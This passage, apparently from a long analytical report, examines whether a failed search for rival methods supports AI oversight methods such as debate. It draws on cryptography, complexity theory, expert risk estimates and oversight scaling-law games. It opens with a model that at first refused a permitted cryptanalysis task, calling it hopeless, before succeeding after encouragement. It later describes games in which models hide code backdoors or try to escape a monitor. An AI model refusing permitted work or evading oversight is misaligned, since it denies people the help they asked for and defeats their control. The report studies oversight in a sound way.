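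The model almost didn't find this improvement. At first it refused to work on the problem and reported that "there's nothing easy to find" in such a heavily studied cipher. A researcher replied that models tend to think the problem is impossible and so don't try. The model then rewrote its own instructions to look for new ideas, and it found the improvement after a few more messages of encouragement. Its first report looked like the result of a failed search, but it mostly repeated what everyone already believed about AES.

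The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog (2026), writes that if AI systems do not break all the hard problems that cryptographers rely on, the best outcome is "real confidence in the problems we've identified". A scheme that survives attackers stronger than humans has better support than one that has survived only human attackers.

### Searching for flaws and searching for rivals

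Cryptographers who attack a scheme are looking for flaws in it, whereas the No Alternatives Argument starts from a failed search for rivals. These searches are easy to confuse, but they support different conclusions.

HAWK was always one of several candidates in its competition, so nobody could have used the No Alternatives Argument for it. Experts trusted it to some extent because they had attacked it without success. Conversely, a method with no rivals could have an obvious flaw.

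A failed search for flaws is also more direct evidence. If a method works, there is no fatal flaw to find, so the search is certain to fail. If it does not work, the search fails only when the searchers miss the flaw. Let s be the initial probability that the method works and m the chance of missing a flaw. Then

P(works | no flaw found) = s / (s + (1 − s)m).

This formula does not include the number of rivals. A failed search for rivals supports the method only indirectly, as evidence about that number, which weakens the support. The table uses the team's initial probability of 0.34 for both kinds of search, and the chances of missing something are again invented.

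| Chance of missing a flaw, or many rivals | Method works, if no rivals found | Method works, if no flaws found |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| 0 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

Neither kind of failed search is strong evidence if the searchers are poor. With perfect searchers, a failed search for flaws would settle whether the method works, while a failed search for rivals would leave the probability that it works at 0.90, the team's estimate for the case where it has no rivals.

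Dawid and colleagues briefly consider reasoning of the first kind, that if a theory were wrong, scientists would have disproved it by now. They argue from the number of alternatives instead. This makes sense for string theory because nobody can test it yet, so the lack of a refutation means little.

An oversight method can be tested more fully than string theory but less fully than a cipher. Researchers can find some of its flaws on paper or with today's models, and they discovered obfuscated arguments by having people play the debaters. A team may therefore get more evidence for its method from a month of attacking it than from a month of looking for a rival. But cryptographers can check an attack by choosing a random key and seeing whether the attack recovers it. Researchers have no such check for a flaw that would appear only when a system is far more capable than its overseers. They could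 miss that flaw because they cannot run the test that would reveal it, just as physicists cannot run one that would refute string theory.

### Algorithms that nobody had found

Complexity theorists often want to know whether a problem has a faster algorithm than the known ones. They usually can't prove that it has none, so for some problems they have adopted the hypothesis that none exists. These hypotheses provide an unusually clean test of the first step in Dawid's argument, from "nobody has found an alternative" to "there are few or none".

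The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list of n add to zero. The method taught in algorithms courses takes on the order of n² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem asks for the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points, and the classical methods take on the order of n³ steps. Despite decades of work, researchers had sped up these methods only by factors that grow more slowly than any fixed power of n. The 3SUM and shortest-paths hypotheses were that no algorithm could lower the exponents 2 and 3 at all.

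In *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, Bill Gasarch published two-year-old notes on why people believed the hypotheses named in the title. The first reason was that many people had tried to find a faster algorithm and failed, which Gasarch called "not mathematical evidence" but worth noting. Another was opinion. For the more famous conjecture that P ≠ NP, Gasarch found the failed attempts less compelling than the theorem that a fast algorithm for one central problem would give fast algorithms for every problem in the large class NP. Gasarch regretted that 3SUM had no comparable theorem.

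Both hypotheses turned out to be false. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, presented an algorithm that solves 3SUM in about n^1.9992 steps and shortest paths in about n^2.9995. Claude discovered the central algorithm, and the two researchers simplified and strengthened it. The improvement is tiny in practice, less than 2% for 3SUM on a list of a billion numbers, ignoring constant factors. But the hypotheses ruled out any reduction in the exponent.

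The algorithm computes only selected entries of the product of two large tables of numbers, and skips operations needed only for the other entries. It does this by modifying a method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982, which uses an identity that Arnold Schönhage published in 1981. Experts knew Coppersmith's paper well, and the previous fastest algorithm for shortest paths used another method from it. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other identities without success, so the search had come close to the answer and still failed.

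Two kinds of proof had made the evidence for the hypotheses look stronger than it was. Some proofs showed that many other problems could be solved faster only if 3SUM or shortest paths could, so each failure to solve one of them faster seemed to add support. These proofs also gave people an explanation for their failures, which may have discouraged further attempts. Other proofs showed that certain restricted types of algorithm could not beat n² or n³, but the new algorithm is not one of those types. Li and colleagues' lower bound for debate protocols has the same limitation, since it covers only protocols that treat human judgement as a black box.

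About six weeks later, *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) presented a different algorithm that also beats n² for 3SUM on whole numbers. Researchers had found no such algorithm in decades of searching, then found two within two months. People search differently once they know there is something to find. In Dawid's terms, at least two alternatives had existed all along, but the difficulty of the search had hidden them.

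In the same month, OpenAI disproved the exponential time hypothesis, which dates from 1999, according to *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) by Gasarch's co-blogger Lance Fortnow. The hypothesis states that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, the problem of whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a certain kind of logical formula, grows exponentially with the number of variables. Of his four favourite hypotheses, Gasarch counted only the unique games conjecture, about the difficulty of finding approximate solutions, as a success, and scored himself "1-for-4".

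Researchers had based many results on the refuted hypotheses. Fischer (2026), in *Beyond 3SUM-Hardness for Geometric Problems*, writes that a large body of results showing that problems are hard has become "vacuous". The links between the problems are still valid, but they are no longer a reason to think the problems are hard. Nobody was harmed, and many of the problems now have faster algorithms.

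### A third of the best-known open problems

These refutations were part of a wider run of resolved problems. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them, and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the six months to early December 2026, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four.

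Decades of human failure on these 32 problems had shown only that a solution was out of reach for the people who tried, with the tools and time they had. The other 68 may include more such problems, so at least 32% of the 100 had gone unsolved because of the searchers' limits.

The comparison with rival methods is imperfect, because most mathematicians expected these problems to have an answer, whereas someone who uses the No Alternatives Argument suspects that there is nothing more to find. The count is therefore evidence of how hard the search is, but little evidence of how many oversight methods are possible. But the argument works only if alternatives are easy to find, and far more people have worked on mathematics, for far longer, than on scalable oversight. If mathematicians could miss this much, a few years without a new oversight method would not be surprising even if many were possible.

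Some problems had also received less attention than their status suggested. On a website that lists the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems, 111 changed from "open" to "solved" over 20 months in 2024 and 2025, but mathematicians had solved some of these years earlier (Quanta Magazine, 2026). How long a problem has been listed as open is thus a poor measure of how hard people have searched for a solution.

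### Why these cases give no base rate

The safety team can't use the share of successes among the cases above as the probability that its own failed search is informative, because the cases aren't a random sample. Philosophers discuss the Higgs mechanism because it is such a good example for Dawid, and the refutations of 2026 were news because they were surprising.

The cases also differ in which outcomes are visible. A list of resolved cases can include a physical theory that an experiment confirmed, but it can include a cipher only if someone broke it, because going unbroken never finally proves a cipher safe. AES has held for 25 years and P ≠ NP for longer, and neither has appeared on such a list. The list therefore makes failed searches in cryptography and complexity theory look less reliable than they are. Gasarch's score has a further problem, since the same algorithm refuted both the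 3SUM and shortest-paths hypotheses, so they are hardly two independent failures.

The choice of problems matters just as much. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that an OpenAI model solved or made progress on 372 of about 4,000 open problems. It fully solved about 63% of the 372, or roughly 6% of the total, compared with djbinder's 32% for the most-discussed problems. The two figures come from different methods and periods, but quoting only the 6% would give a very different impression of how much mathematicians had missed than quoting only the 32%.

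The history of physics has examples for either side. Wolf writes that many theories that once seemed to have no rivals later turned out to be wrong. Van Dongen (2021), in *String theory, Einstein, and the identity of physics*, adds the example of Einstein's search for a unified theory of gravity and electromagnetism. He pursued it for many years with little guidance from experiments, trusting in mathematical simplicity, and it never led to observable predictions.

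Van Dongen also questions whether the starting observation, that scientists see no alternative, is reliable. When researchers compete for centralised funding and referees favour proposals that reflect their own opinions, dissenting approaches tend to disappear. Scientists may then see no alternative because their institutions have stopped supporting people who might develop one.

To get a real base rate, someone would have to pick a past date, list every claim that experts in a field then accepted mainly because they had found no alternative, and check how many turned out to be true, including the dull ones. The rate would apply to oversight methods only if those experts had searched for alternatives about as thoroughly as alignment researchers have.

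## Whether having few rivals makes a method more likely to work

Even if a thorough search had convinced everyone that few rivals to the safety team's method are possible, the team would still need a reason to think this makes its method more likely to work. The formal model assumes this connection. Under assumption A4, more alternatives never make a theory more likely to be adequate, and under A5, they make it less likely in at least one case.

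Van Basshuysen doubts A4 even for theories. Oversight methods raise a further difficulty, because the usual reason for accepting A4 doesn't apply to them. Dawid and his critics write about theories, so this objection and the numerical examples below are this report's own.

### Theories exclude one another, but methods do not

Dawid and colleagues count theories as rivals only if they make different predictions, so at most one can be right about every future experiment. Each additional rival is therefore another way for the existing theory to be wrong, which is why A4 seems natural.

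Methods don't compete in this way. An arch bridge and a suspension bridge can both carry traffic across the same river. If debate leads overseers to correct verdicts, a protocol with only one AI system may do so too. If debate fails, that does not make iterated amplification succeed. Debate and iterated amplification might well fail together, since both rely on people to judge small pieces of a large problem correctly.

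The number of candidates may be irrelevant to whether any one of them works. A candidate here is a method that passes today's tests and appears to meet the requirements, whether or not it would work on far more capable systems. Suppose each candidate has a 0.3 chance of working, independently of the others. Then the team's method has a 0.3 chance whether it has no rivals or nine, and a failed search for rivals doesn't change that probability, as with van Basshuysen's empiricist.

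The search would still matter to anyone who needs at least one method to work. The chance of that is 0.3 with one candidate and 1 − 0.7^10, or about 0.97, with ten.

### The best of a bad lot

In a passage from his 2013 book that Wolf quotes, Dawid says that scientists' theory has good chances if few theories fit the data and "if a viable scientific theory exists". Physicists can usually take the second condition for granted, because nature behaves in some way, so some description of it must agree with all the data. But that description may violate the constraints physicists have imposed.

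Alignment researchers have no assurance that a working oversight method exists, because no law of nature guarantees that a weak overseer can reliably check a much more capable system at an affordable cost. People tried for centuries to build a perpetual motion machine. If only one untested design had remained, its lack of rivals would not have been a reason to expect it to work.

In the example with independent methods, a method has a 0.3 chance of working whether it has no rivals or nine. If the team knew that at least one candidate works, the chance would rise to 1 for a method without rivals, but only to 0.3 / 0.97, or about 0.31, for one of ten candidates.

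In *Laws and Symmetry* (1989), the philosopher Bas van Fraassen raised a related objection to inference to the best explanation, in which people accept the best explanation they have of some facts. He pointed out that this explanation may be only the best of a bad lot. Comparing the available explanations shows which is best, but to believe that explanation, people must also believe that the truth is probably among those they considered, and the comparison cannot show that.

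The No Alternatives Argument partly answers this objection, because it uses the failed search to estimate how many theories lie outside the lot. If there are few, and some theory is right, scientists have probably already found it. But an oversight team faces a worse possibility than the one van Fraassen had in mind. The lot may be bad because no good method exists, in which case a longer search would not help.

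In one reply to van Fraassen, *Is the Best Good Enough?* (1993), Peter Lipton argued that scientists can rank theories reliably only if most of their background theories are roughly right. Scientists accepted those background theories as the best available at the time, so anyone who trusts the ranking has already granted that at least some earlier sets of candidates included a roughly right theory. This reply depends on a field's past successes.

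Lipton also noted that a scientist can ensure that the truth is among the options by comparing a theory with its negation. The team could compare "debate works" with "debate does not work", and one of these must be true. But "debate does not work" isn't a method that somebody could have failed to find, so the team would still have to find out whether debate works.

Others accept the best explanation only if it is also good by an absolute standard. Dawid and colleagues suggest that this inference can be understood as a No Alternatives Argument when "best" means that scientists have found only one satisfactory explanation. The four requirements could serve as the standard for oversight methods, but nobody can yet check whether a method meets them on systems far more capable than their overseers.

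Jonah Schupbach replied in 2014 that the objection has the wrong target. A valid deduction can also lead to a false conclusion if its premises are false, and nobody blames deduction for that. This may defend the rule of inference, but the team still needs to know whether its lot is good.

### When a failed search counts against a method

If a river is shallow, people can wade across in many places, and the first place they pick will probably work. If they search for a long time and find only one possible crossing, the river is probably deep, and they should be more worried about that crossing than they were before the search.

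Some features of the oversight problem could make it easier for every method at once. For example, false arguments might usually contain a flaw that a person can recognise once somebody points it out. Many methods could exploit such flaws, and each would be more likely to work. If false arguments usually lack such flaws, there would be fewer promising methods, and each would be less likely to work.

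The last line of the proof shows the consequence:

P(T,F) − P(T)P(F) = ½ Σ d_j y_i y_k (t_i − t_k)(f_ij − f_kj).

For any two numbers of rivals i and k, with i smaller than k, A3 still makes f_ij − f_kj at least zero. But if methods are more likely to work when there are more of them, t_i − t_k is negative. The product of these differences is then negative or zero for every pair. If it is negative for at least one pair that might occur, the failed search lowers the method's probability. Eva and Hartmann's example about arguments for God's existence relies on the same reversal.

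To see how large the effect can be, suppose, again with invented numbers, that the team thinks there is a 0.3 probability that oversight is a forgiving problem, with many workable methods, and a 0.7 probability that it is an unforgiving one, with few. The team's own method has a 0.7 chance of working if the problem is forgiving and a 0.1 chance if it is unforgiving. The search has a 0.2 chance of finding no rival if the problem is forgiving and a 0.8 chance if it is unforgiving.

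P(T) = 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.28

P(F) = 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.62

P(T|F) = (0.3 × 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.8) / 0.62 = 0.098 / 0.62 ≈ 0.16

The failed search lowered the team's confidence in the method from 0.28 to 0.16, because the probability that the problem is forgiving fell from 0.30 to 0.10. If somebody had found a rival, the method's probability of working would have risen to 0.48.

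Search quality also has the opposite effect here, so a team should be more worried when a thorough search finds no rivals than when a careless one does. If the searchers had a 0.7 chance of missing every rival even when the problem was forgiving, their failure would lower the method's probability only to 0.26. If they were certain to find a rival when the problem was forgiving, it would fall to 0.10.

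On this view, the 2026 protocols that need only one AI system are mildly encouraging for debate, because they suggest the problem has more than one solution. Under A4, they would count against debate.

A4 could still be right about some methods, depending on whether the additional candidates would mostly work or mostly fail. Suppose the team can't tell good candidates from bad ones and has effectively picked one at random. If one of two candidates works, the team has a 1/2 chance of having picked it. With ten candidates, the chance of having picked one that works rises to 8/10 if eight work but falls to 2/10 if only two do, in which case having many rivals makes the chosen method less likely to work. An early form of debate looked sound in theory but was defeated by obfuscated arguments, so it is a real possibility that many plausible candidates would fail.

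The table compares three views on whether having few rivals makes a method more likely to work. In each, the probability of many rivals is 0.3, and the chances of a failed search are the same as before.

| View | Works if there are many rivals | Works if there are few | Before the search | After a failed search | After someone finds a rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra candidates mostly work | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
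| The number of rivals is irrelevant | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Extra candidates mostly fail | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.20 |

If the team divides its confidence equally between the top and bottom rows, a failed search for rivals lowers the probability that its method works from 0.28 to about 0.25. The exact figure means little, but a team that has no opinion about which row is right can't assume that a failed search supports its method.

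### Applying the argument to a claim with exclusive rivals

The team could repair the argument by applying it to a claim about the world instead of a method. One such claim is that honest arguments beat dishonest ones before a given judge, on a stated range of questions and with debaters of stated abilities. Possible rivals are that dishonest arguments win, that neither kind has an advantage, or that honest arguments win only until the debaters become skilled enough. No two of these claims can be true of the same judge over the same range. Some account of how the debates turn out must also be right. This restores the usual reason for A4 and Dawid's condition that something viable exists.

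The team could then reason as the astronomers did when they measured exploding stars. If honest debaters won most debates in its experiments, the team would look for every explanation other than an advantage for honesty. If it found none after a long search, that would support the claim in the way Dawid describes.

One obvious alternative explanation is that today's debaters aren't skilled enough at deception, and that a more capable one might win with a false argument nobody can fault. This explanation fits the same experiments but implies different results for future systems, so it is a rival, and the No Alternatives Argument doesn't apply until researchers rule it out. They could train models to deceive as well as possible and check whether honesty loses its advantage as the models improve. That would help, but it wouldn't test debaters far more capable than the judge.

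The repaired argument also supports less than the team wants. Outer alignment is the part of the problem that concerns how to oversee and reward a system correctly. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, in its authors' summary, claims that debate solves outer alignment only in combination with good human input, a solution to the problem of obfuscated arguments, and guarantees about exploration (roughly, that training tries enough different strategies to find the good ones).

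If the team gives each of these four components a 0.8 chance of holding, independently of the rest, the chance that all four hold is 0.8^4, or about 0.41. To be 90% sure that all four hold, it would need to be about 97% sure of each. An argument from a lack of alternatives could raise one of the four probabilities, but the other three would need their own evidence.

### Adding a reason to think the problem solvable

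The team could instead keep applying the argument to its method and look for an independent reason to believe that some method works under the stated requirements. Let V be the claim that at least one possible method does. The team's method can work only if V is true, so

P(T) = P(V) × P(T|V).

A failed search for rivals can raise P(T|V), the chance that the team's method works if any does, because there are probably fewer rival methods that could work. It can also lower P(V), the chance that any method works, because a search is more likely to fail when no method works. The team's method becomes more likely to work only if the first effect is stronger.

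Suppose that a failed search raises P(T|V) from 0.4 to 0.6, and that the search is twice as likely to fail if no method works as if some method does. The result depends on how confident the team was that the problem is solvable.

| Some method works, before the search | Team's method works, before | Some method works, after a failed search | Team's method works, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
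| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| 1.0 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

With these numbers, the failed search supports the method only if the team already put the probability that the problem is solvable above 0.5. At 0.5, the two effects cancel out.

Theorems about debate are one possible source of confidence. They show that a weak judge can reach correct verdicts about much more capable debaters under certain assumptions, such as perfect play or stable arguments. Those assumptions may not hold in practice, but the theorems still give debate more support than perpetual motion ever had.

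Another source is experience with people who are much better at something than those around them. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Geoffrey Irving gives the example of Lyndon Johnson, who could choose when the US Senate voted while he was its majority leader. Johnson watched senators come and go from the chamber and called the vote when enough opponents were out of the room. Irving thinks an equally skilled opponent could have pointed out the trick and got the rule changed, and that a training process could include such an opponent by design. The example makes it more plausible that competition can restrain a very capable agent, although Johnson and his colleagues were far closer in ability than people and a superintelligent system would be.

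The drawback of this repair is that much of the support for the method then comes from the independent reason. If that reason raises the probability of V from 0.5 to 0.9, the method's probability rises from 0.20 to 0.36 before anyone counts the failed search. The search then adds another 0.13, but it would have added nothing without the independent reason.

The team's reason for expecting a solution must also suggest that there are few. If it shows that oversight is easy, there are probably many ways to do it, and a failed search mostly suggests that people searched badly. A theorem that one type of protocol works and most others can't would be ideal. Li and colleagues' lower bound provides part of this by ruling out protocols of a certain kind that use far fewer resources, but it does not show that the remaining ones work in practice.

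### How far experts disagree about the difficulty

The probability that the problem is solvable matters so much here that it would be convenient if experts agreed on it. They don't.

Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, drew a graph of possible difficulty levels for making AI safe. The levels range from trivial to as hard as settling whether P equals NP, with building a steam engine and the Apollo programme in between. Different groups disagree widely about how likely each level is.

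Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, is near the easy end, and told the interviewer Liron Shapira that alignment "has been basically solved".

Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, takes a middle position. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025), Hubinger considers current models fairly well aligned but thinks the difficulty could still be at the Apollo level, or even close to that of P versus NP, though Hubinger is somewhat sceptical of the latter. If developers only had to train away bad behaviour that they can easily detect, Hubinger would place the problem at the steam-engine level or below and expect them to succeed. A reply, *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*, argues that developers and governments would probably fail even at that level unless they took the risk of extinction more seriously.

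Hubinger is cautious mainly because researchers have not yet faced the hard part, which is overseeing systems smarter than people. People can still read a record of what a model did and correct its mistakes, which they could not reliably do with a smarter system. Hubinger wrote that current models could produce records too long for a person to review comfortably, but not ones beyond human understanding.

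Jan Leike, first author of the recursive reward modelling paper, likewise told Transformer in *No, alignment isn't solved* that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman yet. Models have since beaten experts at some problems in cryptography and complexity theory, but people could check those results, so they don't show how well oversight will work when nobody can check a model's work.

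Hubinger also estimated the risk from particular causes. At the beginning of 2024, the largest was that extensive training on long-term tasks, such as running a business, would select for systems that seek power and hide it. Hubinger gave this a 20–25% chance of being a catastrophic problem. Almost two years later, Hubinger still considered it the most worrying cause, mainly because developers had done little training of that kind, so researchers had hardly any evidence about it. Hubinger initially put the chance that models become misaligned from the initial training on text alone at 5–10%, then lowered it to 1–5% after larger models showed no sign of such misalignment.

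On oversight, Hubinger writes that "there are many possible ideas here" and calls this fortunate. This reaction fits the view that more candidates make success more likely. The number of ideas would be a problem for someone using the No Alternatives Argument to support one of them, because that argument depends on the idea having few rivals.

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the original papers on debate and iterated amplification, is more worried. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, September 2026), he cites "the continued difficulty of alignment" and says the AI industry is not on track to bring the risk of losing control down to an acceptable level. Two months later, in the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the risk of an AI takeover within a year closer to 10% than to 1%. According to Patel's summary, Christiano thinks no single current approach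 has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, and the hope is that AI systems will work out a solution themselves.

The hope that future AI systems will find a better method is hard to combine with the No Alternatives Argument, because anyone who expects this believes that there are good methods nobody has thought of. The methods proposed so far may be what van Fraassen calls a "bad lot", with a good method outside it.

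Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, holds a view nearly opposite to Pope's. The institute's *The Problem* (2024) says its researchers believe that developing smarter-than-human AI this decade would lead to an unprecedented catastrophe. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records a debate between Yudkowsky and Irving at a conference in August 2026. Yudkowsky began by saying that aligning superintelligence is "beyond the reach of current human institutions or their close neighbors", and Irving indicated strong disagreement.

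Although Irving disagrees with Yudkowsky, he isn't confident in today's methods. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he says that the AI companies' mixture of character training, scalable oversight and monitoring could work, but that nobody has a strong argument that it will. He expects something like a phase shift when systems pass human level, and all the data that companies have comes from before that point. He recalls disagreeing with Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, around 2018 about whether good behaviour would carry over to more capable systems, and neither has persuaded the other in the eight years since.

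Yudkowsky's statement also leaves open whether a solution exists in principle. If a working method exists that nobody could find, V is true but the team's own method is more likely to fail. Confidence that the problem is solvable therefore supports the team's method only to the extent that people like its members could find the solution.

A failed search for rivals would not bring these experts closer together. In the last table, someone who starts with a 0.9 probability that some method works raises their probability for the team's method from 0.36 to 0.49, while someone who starts at 0.2 lowers theirs from 0.08 to 0.07. The optimist was four and a half times as confident in the method as the pessimist before the search failed, and is more than seven times as confident afterward. These figures illustrate what can happen and are not estimates by Pope or Yudkowsky.

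## Whether alignment research has the track record the argument needs

Physicists' early trust in the Higgs mechanism rested partly on the tested success of the rest of the standard model. Dawid holds that none of his three arguments can be shown to be significant alone, and that significant non-empirical confirmation requires tested success elsewhere in the same field. The safety team therefore needs to know whether oversight research has had any such success.

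### How past success helps

A failed search for alternatives won't persuade anyone who suspects that the searchers were not "diligent or clever enough", as Dawid puts it. The meta-inductive argument appeals to a record of success in the field, which poor searching can't explain. Suppose scientists also found no alternatives to earlier theories, and those theories usually passed their tests. If many alternatives to each theory had gone undiscovered, scientists would often have settled on a wrong theory, and more of the theories would have failed. Such successes would therefore suggest that there were few alternatives to find.

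In return, the No Alternatives Argument helps to decide which earlier theories count towards the track record. The success of earlier theories is little evidence for a new one unless it resembles them in a relevant way. Dawid suggests that having no known alternatives is such a resemblance.

The worked example can show how much a record might add. After the failed search, the team's method had a 0.43 probability of working, and the probability that the search had been hard was 0.77. Now suppose that researchers had already tested up to three other methods for which nobody had found a rival. Assume also that the methods in this field either all have no rivals or all have many. As before, a method has a 0.9 chance of working in the first case and 0.2 in the second. If all three passed, the probability of no rivals becomes

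(1/3 × 0.9³) / (1/3 × 0.9³ + 2/3 × 0.2³) ≈ 0.98.

| Earlier methods that passed | No rivals | Search was hard | Team's method works |
|---|---|---|---|
| No record | 0.33 | 0.77 | 0.43 |
| 1 of 1 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| 3 of 3 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.88 |
| 2 of 3 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| 1 of 3 | 0.03 | 0.89 | 0.22 |

Three successes bring the probability of a hard search back almost to its starting value of 0.50. The failed search then adds little support, since the track record alone would have given the method a probability of 0.87.

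A track record can also support an oversight method without showing that it has few rivals, which matters because having few rivals may not make a method more likely to work. Engineers trust a new bridge because similar bridges have stood, regardless of how many other designs were possible.

### Unexpected explanations

Wolf illustrates Dawid's remaining argument, the one from unexpected explanations, with gauge symmetry. Physicists introduced it to make their calculations give finite results, and it then also accounted for the range of elementary particles.

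Dawid takes such unexpected explanations as evidence that few theories are possible. If ten problems need solving and hundreds of theories are possible, there is no particular reason to expect a theory that solves one problem to solve another. But if only two theories are possible and together they solve all ten problems, they must solve at least five each on average.

Dawid worries that string theory may be so hard that physicists can't judge what alternatives are possible. The theory's unexpected explanations also ease this worry, he argues, because physicists must understand the subject fairly well to have found them.

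Dawid acknowledges a gap in the argument from unexpected explanations. The problems a theory solves may be connected at a deeper level, so that any reasonable theory that solved one would solve the others too. Oriti takes this as a reason to combine the argument with deliberately developing many alternatives.

### Counting a success twice

In 2018, Cristin Chall objected to using the standard model's success as support for string theory. As Wolf summarises the objection, a successor theory must reproduce everything its predecessor got right. Scientists therefore already count the predecessor's evidence when they assess the successor, and adding the meta-inductive argument means counting it twice.

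Dawid (2020) defends his approach against this and other criticisms in *Meta-Empirical Confirmation*. According to Wolf, Dawid replies that the success of a research programme is a different kind of evidence from the measurements themselves. The standard model predicts what a detector will record, but neither it nor string theory predicts that physicists who rely on certain principles will keep producing successful theories.

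The reply seems right, but it doesn't remove the danger. One set of measurements can support a theory directly and also show that the field's methods are reliable, and a single calculation can include both effects. But someone who treats the two effects as independent pieces of evidence will still be too confident.

Oversight researchers could easily count the same evidence twice. If a team assessing debate treats experiments on debate as tests of the method, it can't also count them as the field's record of success. It would need results on other methods to have a separate record.

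### Cosmic inflation

Wolf's study of cosmic inflation shows how to apply all three arguments and reach a negative verdict without dismissing the theory. Alan Guth came across inflation, the extremely fast expansion of the early universe, while studying another question, the effects of phase transitions in particle physics theories.

Inflation turned out to explain several puzzles. Opposite parts of the sky have the same temperature to within about one part in 100,000, although in the older big bang model they could never have influenced each other. If inflation happened, they were once close together. Rapid expansion would also explain why space is nearly flat, and quantum fluctuations during the expansion could have grown into galaxies. Wolf considers this a strong case of unexpected explanation.

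Wolf calls the No Alternatives Argument for inflation premature, because physicists are still working through its rivals. In the most prominent ones, the universe slowly contracted before it began to expand, which, like inflation, would make it flat and uniform. Many of these models become unstable when contraction turns into expansion, and avoiding this requires complicated changes to the theory of gravity. But inflation has problems too. It appears to need a very unusual starting state, and astronomers have not detected the primordial gravitational waves that many of its simpler versions predict. Most physicists prefer inflation, but their preference doesn't show that it has no viable alternatives.

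The meta-inductive argument fails for another reason. Dawid and the philosopher Casey McCoy had argued that past success in particle physics and cosmology supports inflation. Wolf compares their argument with cases where such reasoning worked and finds that, in those cases, the earlier successes were much more closely connected to the new idea. The standard model could not fit the known particle masses without the Higgs mechanism. General relativity had passed tests in the solar system, and in 1930 Arthur Eddington showed that Einstein's model of an unchanging universe was unstable, so anyone who trusted the theory had to accept that the universe expands or contracts.

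Inflation has no such connection. The big bang model fits the observations without it, given the right starting conditions. Inflation makes those conditions less puzzling, but no established theory requires it. Wolf says the verdict would change if astronomers detected primordial gravitational waves with properties that neither the plain big bang model nor the rivals could produce, because cosmologists would then need something like inflation to fit the data.

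Debate is in a weaker position than inflation on this test. No well-tested theory of machine learning depends on debate or implies that it will work on more capable systems.

### What would count as a record

Past success supports only the kind of reasoning that produced it. Physicists have long preferred "natural" theories, whose constants need no delicate adjustment, and this preference led to a correct limit on the mass scale of the charm quark before anyone had found the particle. But *What Naturalness Measures* (2026) argues that this and similar successes came from specific arguments about symmetry, so they do not support the disputed general practice of calling a theory implausible because its constants look finely adjusted.

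The corresponding mistake in alignment would be to cite the success of training on human feedback. Developers have used it very effectively on tasks that people can judge, but scalable oversight is for tasks that people can't judge.

To build a relevant track record, researchers would first predict how often a particular overseer, using a particular method, should reach the right verdict when overseeing a specified range of stronger systems. When those systems arrived, the researchers would run the test with the answers hidden from the overseer and publish the result whether or not the method passed. Several such predictions, for different methods and increasingly large gaps in ability, would give the team something like the physicists' record.

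### Four games between overseers and stronger systems

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, provide the means to make such predictions. They treat oversight as a game between a "Guard", which oversees, and a usually stronger "Houdini", which tries to defeat the oversight. Each language model gets a separate rating for each role, on the Elo scale that chess players use. If the Guard's rating is G and the Houdini's is H, the Guard should win with probability

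1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

Equal ratings give the Guard a 50% chance, and a Guard 400 points behind wins one game in eleven.

They used four games:

- In Mafia, five villagers try to identify the one player who is secretly eliminating them.
- In Debate, a judge reads the arguments of two debaters and picks the correct answer.
- In Backdoor Code, one model hides a malicious function in a program and another inspects it.
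- In Wargames, a fictional company's AI tries to escape while a monitor tries to stop it, and a third model decides what happens.

Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with the models' general ability, measured by a public ranking of chatbots. In Debate, more capable judges did better on the main set of questions, but more capable debaters were no better at defeating them. The pattern was the same in Wargames. In Backdoor Code, greater ability helped the attacker more than the inspector. Stronger attackers did better only because their backdoors were more likely to work; they were no better at hiding a working one.

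The researchers also calculated how well oversight would work in stages, with a trusted model overseeing a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Smaller gaps make each stage more likely to succeed, but every stage has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Suppose, as an invented example, that the strongest system is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, each of those points is worth one point in the game, and the game favours overseers by 400 points. Overseeing the strongest system directly then succeeds 50% of the time. With one intermediate model, each of the two stages succeeds 76% of the time, and both succeed 58% of the time. With four stages, the chance per stage rises to 85%, but the chance that all four succeed is only 52%. If the game doesn't favour overseers, direct oversight succeeds 9% of the time and two stages only 6%.

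Engels and colleagues calculated the following success rates for their own games, with a gap of 400 points in general ability and the best number of stages.

| Game | Calculated success rate |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The rates fall further as the system being overseen gets stronger. For comparison, the paper cites a US limit for nuclear reactors of one case of core damage per 10,000 years of operation.

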